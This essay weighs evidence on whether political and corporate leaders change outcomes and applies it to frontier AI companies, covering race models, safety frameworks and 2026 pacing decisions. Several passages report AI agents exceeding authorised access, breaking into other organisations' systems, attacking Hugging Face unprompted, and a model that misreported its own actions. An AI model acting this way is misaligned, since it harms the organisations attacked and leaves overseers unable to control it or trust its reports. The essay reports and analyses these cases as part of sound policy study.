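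Studies have established reasonably well that national leaders affect growth. Autocrats plausibly affect it more, but that finding depends on which growth data one uses. The best support for it comes from the assassination study, which relied on political records rather than growth data. The evidence gives very little support to confident claims about which leaders were good for growth.

### Chief executives

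Companies have the same problem of cause and effect, because boards dismiss chief executives when profits fall. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) avoided it by studying hospital stays, which remove the chief executive temporarily without changing who holds the job. In data on 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012, chief executives had a significant effect on profitability and investment, while hospital stays by other senior executives had no similar effect. The effect of chief executives was larger in growing firms, family-controlled firms and industries that depend on highly skilled staff. Bennedsen and colleagues (2010) had earlier found that performance also fell after chief executives died, but not after board members did.

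These studies show that firms suffer without their chief executive, but not that a different person in the job would have made different choices. Someone can be essential to an organisation from day to day and still be highly replaceable, just as an airliner needs a pilot but most qualified pilots would land it in the same place.

Management researchers have tried to estimate the "CEO effect", the share of the variation in companies' performance associated with who is in charge. Donald Hambrick and Timothy Quigley attributed about 38 per cent of the variation in return on assets to chief executives, as quoted in Eagle Talon Partners' *The CEO Effect on Firm Performance*. But Markus Fitza used results from the 1,500 largest American firms between 1993 and 2012 to argue that most of the performance credited to chief executives could be due to chance (Carrier Management, 2015).

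Chance can look like talent. If profits were pure luck and every chief executive served five years, some would still have better five-year averages than others, and the variance of those averages would be one-fifth of the variance of yearly profits. A researcher who attributed all of that variance to the chief executives would report a CEO effect of 20 per cent when the true effect was zero.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance*, replied that Fitza's method greatly overstated the role of chance. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that more advanced methods do not remove the problem. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*, applied Hambrick and Quigley's technique to a much larger American sample and again found a high CEO effect. The first result is therefore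 less likely to have been a quirk of the sample, but a larger sample alone cannot show that the technique separates skill from luck. The CEO effect is probably above zero, but the 38 per cent figure is not reliable enough to use in an argument about AI.

### How leaders are selected

The political scientist Gautam Mukunda argues in *Indispensable* (2012) that leaders differ most from the people who might have had the job instead when their organisation has vetted them least. A party or large company that watches people for decades will weed out anyone too unusual, so those who reach the top resemble their closest rivals, and it matters little which of them wins. Leaders who skip most of this process, because they inherit the post, seize it or rise suddenly in a crisis, are more likely to be brilliant and also more likely to be disastrous.

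Mukunda's best-known example is Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress when he beat William Seward, a far more experienced politician, for the Republican nomination in 1860. Mukunda also found that American presidents with little experience of high office tended to be near the top or bottom of historians' rankings.

There have been fewer than 50 presidents, and reputation does not directly measure a president's effect. Crises may also explain part of the pattern, since they bring outsiders to power and give whoever is in office a chance to become famous for success or failure. Jones and Olken's data offer some separate support. Among the autocrats who died, one of their two tests found substantial effects for those who had seized power and none for the others. But each group had only 13 autocrats, and the other test's results were much less clear.

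If Mukunda is right, democratic leaders may have shown no effect on growth partly because parties choose similar people. A country worried about reckless leaders could then vet them better instead of limiting what they may do, though vetting also keeps out the unusually good.

### What applies to AI companies

Most frontier AI companies have lightly vetted leaders. Altman, Amodei, Musk and Zuckerberg all helped to found the companies they run, so no board compared them with similar candidates after a long career inside the company. Pichai, who spent more than a decade at Google before becoming its chief executive, is much closer to Mukunda's vetted leader. Founders face a different filter, since investors and customers abandon most start-ups. That process rewards people who can raise money, recruit and move fast, but it barely tests their caution about catastrophic risks. The surviving founders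 may therefore be similarly ambitious but differ greatly in how they handle danger.

Frontier AI companies also resemble the Danish firms in which chief executives mattered most, because they are growing quickly and depend on highly skilled staff. Founders who hold lasting voting control are somewhat like a controlling family. Zuckerberg, who can outvote every other Meta shareholder, is perhaps the closest to an autocrat who answers to no party or legislature. The comparison is limited because a company's researchers and customers can leave more easily than an autocrat's subjects.

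These similarities make it reasonable to expect that replacing one AI founder with another would change more than replacing one career manager with another, but we cannot infer how much or in which direction. We also cannot infer from a leader's 1.5-percentage-point effect on growth how far a chief executive can change a 5 per cent risk of disaster, because growth happens every year and can recover from a bad one, while a catastrophe might happen once. The evidence for leader effects is weakest for war, which is the closest thing to a catastrophe in these studies.

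There are also far too few AI leaders to study this way. Jones and Olken found only 57 usable leaders' deaths in 55 years of history, and revised data still overturned part of their result. Only a handful of companies have trained frontier models, and most have had one or two chief executives. If nobody can tell from nearly two decades of growth figures whether Deng was good for China's economy, a few years without a disaster are very weak evidence of whether a particular founder is managing the risk well.

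These methods also don't measure some of a leader's influence. Easterly and Pennings acknowledge that their approach would give too little credit to people like Nelson Mandela, who may have changed their countries permanently, because it counts only growth during the leader's time in office. Founders choose a company's legal structure and first researchers, and set its early habits. If those choices last under the founder's successors, comparing growth or safety before and after the founder's departure would miss their effect.

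## How competition limits the head of an AI company

Founders may differ greatly in how they handle danger, but rivals can stop those differences from affecting what happens. The argument depends on replaceability, the degree to which a successor or rival would have done the same thing in a person's place.

Suppose the head of a leading company stops training new models for a year so that safety work can catch up. Rivals release better models, and her customers switch to them. With lower sales, she struggles to raise money for computers, and researchers who want to work on the best systems leave. Then either the board replaces her with someone who resumes training, or rivals overtake the company. Dangerous systems arrive at about the same time as they would have without the pause, and she no longer has any say over them.

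Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that each company can slow itself but not the others. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said much the same. The argument holds only if rivals are close behind and can quickly match whatever the leading company holds back. The version in which the board replaces the company's head also requires investors who can remove her.

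### How well the argument fits the companies of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years, and their products are fairly interchangeable, according to *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026). If one of them stopped, the others would probably reach any given capability at most a few months later than it would have. Cotra expects that this could change once AI systems do most AI research, because a lead of a few months might then become a huge lead in capability, which would make the leading company much harder to replace.

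There is less direct evidence on imitation. The three companies could hardly have stayed so close if one had kept a crucial method to itself, but they may have had the same ideas at the same time. Either imitation or independent discovery would be enough for the replaceability argument.

The claim about investors is the weakest, because Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders and Meta's cannot outvote Zuckerberg. But even a leader whom nobody can dismiss has to pay the company's bills. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because that figure includes more kinds of agreement. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic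 had $131 billion in hand before going public. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Its cash and the sale proceeds together equal about three-fifths of the lower figure and less than a third of the higher one.

Anthropic has years to make its payments, and its business brought in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it could afford a short delay. A long delay would be much harder, because Anthropic needs sales to grow enough to cover the remaining payments. Some of its suppliers also finance it. Broadcom, for example, sells it computing equipment, offers to lend it money to buy that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its shares, as Zinner describes.

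A founder with voting control can keep her job while the company falls behind, which a hired chief executive probably could not do. But voting control does not stop customers from replacing the company with a competitor.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners.

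A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

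se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If n is the number of teams and e is the hostility between them, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. With four teams, hostility of 0.5 and μ of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 1/(0.5 × 4) = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With only two teams and the same hostility and μ, both choose complete safety.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', it chooses

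s = x/(en − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and its safety depends on its lead over the second, Δ:

s = Δ/e

again up to 1. At that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. Averaging over the possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
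|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 teams, e = 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 teams, e = 1 | 75% | 80% | 80% |

In this model, more hostility between teams raises the risk, and more teams usually do too. The risk is always lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ at 5 and hostility at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

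The model also shows that competition can make a cautious leader nearly irrelevant, while a reckless one still matters a lot. Take the four teams that chose a safety level of 0.5 without knowing any capabilities. If one leader switches to complete safety and the others do not react, her chance of winning falls from 25 to 1.6 per cent, but the risk of disaster falls only from 50 to 49 per cent. If she instead drops all precautions, her chance of winning rises to 73 per cent and the risk rises to 87 per cent.

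These percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race with one winner, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release AI models repeatedly, so they can learn from smaller accidents, and customers or governments can punish them between releases. The result also depends on how much speed a company gains by cutting safety. If it gains very little, μ is large and even hostile rivals can be careful without losing much speed.

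### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Competition also appears in the companies' own safety rules. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models add to that already posed by rivals' models.

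OpenAI's clause allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may apply weaker security to a model if public models with weaker security are at least as capable. Meta treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe could not happen without that particular model, so a rival's similar model might be enough for Meta to stop treating its own as critical.

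The reasoning is that if a terrorist can get help from one company's model, strict safeguards on another company's model achieve little. Williams and colleagues point out that the terrorist might not know about the unsafe model, might find it hard to switch, or might do more harm with both. This reasoning is even weaker for accidents, because each unsafe model adds its own risk. Companies also have trouble measuring the dangers of their own models, let alone a competitor's.

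Even with perfect measurements, these clauses let the least careful company lower everyone's standards. OpenAI's promise to stay safer than the rival helps only a little, because OpenAI could keep it while greatly weakening its own safeguards.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised stricter safeguards as its models gained more dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards are not ready, according to PC Gamer.

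The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy already allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival that was passing one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk. If Anthropic loosened its restrictions for this reason, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

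When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version of its policy, it credited the old version with pushing it to develop filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. It switched these on, along with other protections, in May 2025. But the policy's thresholds proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and a long laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. The federal government had done little. Some of the safeguards that later thresholds might require, such as security against the most capable state hackers, were more than any single company could provide.

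Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed the next threshold, because the declaration could have forced the company to pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved some of the more demanding future ones to a list of industry-wide recommendations. It also promised public goals for safety work and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

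What Anthropic will now do about a highly capable model depends partly on its rivals:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models, or close to having them, have strong safeguards | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

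The table includes no commitment to delay when rivals are close and some of them are careless. That is the most likely situation, given how close the leading companies are. If Anthropic then justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models are dangerous too, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. Williams and Freund also disliked the policy change at first, but changed their minds because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to one Anthropic would not follow. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

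This is good evidence for the replaceability argument, since competition changed the policy of a company whose leaders say they exist to make AI safe. But Anthropic also blamed poor measurements and inactive governments, and a company that profits from continuing has an interest in saying that rivals leave it no choice. The change also did not reduce Amodei's freedom. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified on its policy page that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and Amodei chose to delay training its next model that November. The old rule, if Anthropic had kept to it, would have decided some of these cases in advance. Without it, more depends on what Amodei, the board and the trustees think at the time.

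### Leaders whom investors cannot remove

Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's founders can overrule even the Long-Term Benefit Trust if they have the employees' support. The trust gains control once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

At OpenAI, by contrast, a non-profit foundation has appointed all the directors since the company restructured in October 2025, Fortune (2026) reports. Ordinary investors therefore cannot vote Altman out. The directors may not be able to remove him either, since an earlier OpenAI board dismissed him in 2023 and had to take him back. A paper that Fortune describes argues that the attempt damaged safety, because Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading researchers left. This is only one case, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if the board had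 not dismissed him.

Leaders can also change the race, especially early on. Amodei and his co-founders added a competitor when they left OpenAI to start Anthropic. In the race model with hostility of 0.5, μ of 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, adding a fourth team raises the risk from 33 to 50 per cent. A careful newcomer has to improve the other teams' behaviour a good deal to offset that increase.

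Anthropic did influence other companies. By its own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its first policy. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that followed in all. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later drew on the idea. But Anthropic may not have been necessary for this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had helped develop the idea and was promoting it, so another company might have gone first.

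### Are companies with one person in control less safe?

Some people who follow AI safety claim that developers under one person's control (Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) have worse safety records than those where control is shared more widely (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). One explanation would be that people who keep sole control tend to like risk.

The dates of the companies' safety frameworks fit the claim. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024, while Meta did not publish one until February 2025 and DeepSeek was not among the 13 organisations that had one by October 2025. The record of accidents fits less well. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests in 2026 got around network restrictions and broke into parts of another company's systems. Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised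 access to real organisations' systems. These companies looked for such incidents and disclosed them, and companies that have reported none might simply not have looked.

Six companies is also a very small sample. If control had nothing to do with safety, the three individually controlled companies would still have the three worst records one time in 20. If we count Anthropic's seven founders as a controlling group, there are four such companies, and they would include the three with the worst records one time in five. Meta and DeepSeek have also published model weights, which might explain much of the difference in their reputations.

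A better argument against individual control assumes only that sole owners vary more, not that they are worse on average. In the race example, replacing an ordinary leader with one who is equally likely to be completely careful or completely reckless raises the average risk from 50 to 68 per cent. Even the best possible leader barely lowers the risk in this race, so someone who expects disaster anyway would gain little by gambling on an unusual leader.

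### "If we do not build it, someone else will"

A company head who thinks AI is dangerous may argue that refusing to build it would achieve nothing because others would build it anyway, but being replaceable does not make someone innocent. Williams and colleagues illustrate this with a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even without working in that owner's mine, yet courts in some countries would hold every owner liable.

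The defence is often factually wrong as well. Another developer adds its own risk of an accident and may push the others to hurry.

It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a careful company at the frontier makes the world safer. If rivals would do everything that company does, its presence cannot help. The two claims are compatible only if rivals would replace its products but not its safety work, which is roughly what Anthropic's new policy implies. To judge that, we would need to know which safety methods other companies took from Anthropic and would not have developed without it. Anthropic's weapons filters may be one example, since some companies now have similar ones.

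Someone who sincerely believes that only competition keeps them from slowing down should want a rule that binds everybody. Williams and Freund apply this to Anthropic, whose efforts to get stronger regulation seemed to them less than its own reasoning required.

Being replaceable also doesn't excuse the head of an AI company from taking precautions that barely slow the company down. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask companies to publish who can stop a model and who answers for each major decision to go ahead, which a company can do without giving its rivals any lead. They examined 50 older safeguards from other fields and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule without waiting for the rest. They chose the 50 themselves, so we can't tell from them how often going first works.

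## What changed when company leaders chose to slow down in 2026

Between July and December 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies went from calling for regulation to delaying some of their own work. The episode is the closest thing to a test of how much a leader's decision can change when rivals are only months behind.

### From regulation to pacing

In June, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. By July, Altman and Hassabis had published plans of their own, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and the United States to set the rules, but they disagreed about who should have the final say:

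| Leader | Model for the regulator | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The agency that regulates American aviation | Block a model's release from the first day |
| Hassabis | The American brokerage industry's self-regulator | Review models voluntarily at first, perhaps compulsorily later |
| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Certify countries and companies, and use access to models and markets as leverage |

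These plans dealt with testing and certification. A separate idea was pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable AI systems so that safety work can keep up. Anthropic had raised it in a June report that Fudan University summarises, but said that a pause by one company would accomplish much less than a joint one. In late July, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support work on pacing.

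Accidents then led to the first slowdowns. Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. It was the second leading company to disclose such a pause, after OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company used the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it trains and tests models. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These pauses reveal little about the companies' leaders, because anyone running a company whose models had just broken into other people's systems would have good reasons to pause.

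### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI systems were doing more of the research that improves AI, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

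Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
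3. Democracies try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Amodei also wrote that pacing would not mean halting training.

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk responded within about an hour by posting "Dario is right." Altman agreed on the need for pacing at 12.30, and by 7 p.m. Hassabis had called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In Berkowitz's account, neither Musk nor Hassabis announced a specific measure. Altman went further, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. He said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and he told staff that the company was considering slowing development.

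But Altman gave the interview about the share sale the day before Amodei's essay appeared. Gibson also reports that, a week earlier, OpenAI had postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards. At least part of OpenAI's caution therefore did not depend on Amodei.

The four men were also under the same outside pressure. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned in public protest, midterm elections were 51 days away, and members of Congress were asking to stay in session to act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, a statement like this was likely that autumn, and Amodei mostly influenced its timing and content. His influence still mattered somewhat, since Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown.

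David Sacks, by then a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

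OpenAI lost something real by giving up a nearly finished product, but a less cautious chief executive might also have held it back, because an assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is a bad product. The loss was limited. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had launched three other GPT-6 models that same month. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* records the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only about a month longer than planned for an improved Astra.

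Anthropic's main measures came on 30 November, in the second of Amodei's essays. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first phase in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data.) Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, lists the other steps:

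- Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that improve its models to safety and security work, having already moved dozens.
- It had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited internal use of one model until it could do more tests.
- It would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving capabilities.

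Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei said it would recover some of the lost time but far from all of it. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is some evidence against the idea that shareholders punish any company that slows down, although share prices move for many reasons. Anthropic's founders could also have outvoted the other shareholders anyway.

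It is harder to establish how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later phases of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would expose such a trick. A third thought the race had eased, because OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems and Chinese companies were finding it harder to train their models on the outputs of American models. If so, Amodei was able to wait partly because his rivals had slowed down.

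### How six weeks become two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, estimated how much these measures would delay dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median of 2 to 3 days for the training delay, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate comes from a simulation of AI progress, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains how an earlier version worked. That version starts from the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, and extends the trend until AI can do all of a company's coding. It then estimates how soon AI will match the best human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them. AI can then do all AI research, and the last stage simulates how quickly it improves itself. At every stage, better AI speeds up the work that leads to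 the next improvement. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different assumptions to get a range of dates, which they can compare with and without a policy.

A simplified calculation shows why a six-week delay can set research back by much less than six weeks. Suppose the next model would let Anthropic's researchers work 7 per cent faster than the current one does. They carry on working during the delay, and the training run that starts in January uses whatever they have discovered since November. Over the 42 days, they lose only the extra 7 per cent, or just under three days of work. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they would need 21 days to catch up. The same delay therefore slows progress more as AI takes over more of the research.

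*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls this stock of unused discoveries an "overhang". It lets a company catch up quickly once a limit ends, and other people can steal it while the limit is in place.

A waiting period does more than a single delay if it applies to every new model:

| Measure | Delay until AI does all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
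|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, throughout | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

These are also Lifland's medians, and he stresses that the uncertainty is large. Amodei wants legislators to require the longer wait. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version only as an experiment, so it may not last long enough to have the effect in the table. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

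Many of the simulation's inputs are guesses. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a variant in which AI is slower to learn whether a research result has real value. That one change moved the date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) used 8 parameters instead of 33 and also got later dates than the AI Futures Project, although it came out before the acceleration that summer. An error in the dates doesn't necessarily make the estimated delay equally wrong, because it affects the runs both with and without the policy.

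A more important limitation is that the figure of 2 to 3 days covers only the direct effect on AI progress. If OpenAI or Google carries on and builds dangerous AI first, Anthropic's delay may not postpone it at all. On the other hand, the figure leaves out the transfer of staff, any safety improvements they make, and the effect of Anthropic's example on the law. Lifland estimates that a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone fully automated AI research by about two months. Nobody has measured whether Anthropic's example made such a law more likely, but if it raised the chance by just five percentage points, it would add about three days of delay on average, as much as the training delay itself.

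### Whether rivals copy good practice

Amodei expects much of the benefit of Anthropic's restraint to come from the Race to the Top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice led them to choose Anthropic, and writes that this works "almost without fail" once a few have done so. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Other companies can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses help outsiders oversee the industry.

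Showing that a rival acted after Anthropic is easier than showing that it acted because of Anthropic. The cause is unclear for the safety frameworks, because METR was promoting them too. It is also unclear in the more recent case of outside evaluators. Seventeen days after Anthropic committed to them, the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's influence, but the government was spreading the practice, and recruits may have had nothing to do with it.

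Restraint that delays a company's own work has a weaker record of getting others to follow. In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei said Anthropic had held back the first version of its Claude model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, before Claude came out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was the first to disclose a pause in training, so Anthropic could hardly have set the example.

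It is too early to know whether anyone will copy the delay of November 2026. Rojas notes that OpenAI and Google have kept up frequent model updates. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that would bind all developers, which is different from following Anthropic's example. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but think companies could get around it, since later phases of training might be enough to produce an AI that matches the best human researchers.

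These few cases suggest that a leader can get others to adopt precautions that barely slow development, but that those that slow it more usually need an agreement or a law. Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works best when Anthropic is ahead, which speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad tradeoff because he thinks even Anthropic's precautions are badly inadequate. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, the company could still influence others from second place. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits want.

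### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting him shape the rules for his own industry. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Altman put off OpenAI's share sale, but Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public.

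Karpf is most persuasive on outside evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can fine them. An evaluator who works in Anthropic's offices and does the same job as its employees for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply to work there. Karpf expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop its fraud.

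METR has shown some independence since Karpf wrote, saying publicly in November that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company still decides how much of outside evaluators' evidence the public sees.

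The charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is less convincing. He has called for a federal agency that could block releases, and in his November essay he proposed letting the government also stop dangerous training inside companies. His proposal would leave states free to pass stronger rules and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness. Such a law would give public officials much of the decision, though it would not guarantee that they use the power well. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns about one common version, in which a company may deploy a model once it has persuaded auditors that the model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under commercial pressure might approve dangerous models.

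Other critics doubt that Anthropic should be at the frontier at all. On 18 November, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), they accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause. The signatories included safety researchers, people who want AI development to go faster, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

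Amodei gave a partial answer in his essay twelve days later, which announced the delay and proposed a speed limit on automated AI research. His underlying defence is still that others would build the technology anyway. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this argument with invented numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is 80 per cent when Anthropic gets there first and 60 per cent when a rival does, Anthropic should not stop alone. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but the commenter assumed that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals and that its presence does not make them hurry, both of which the critics dispute.

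### Whether companies can slow down enough without China

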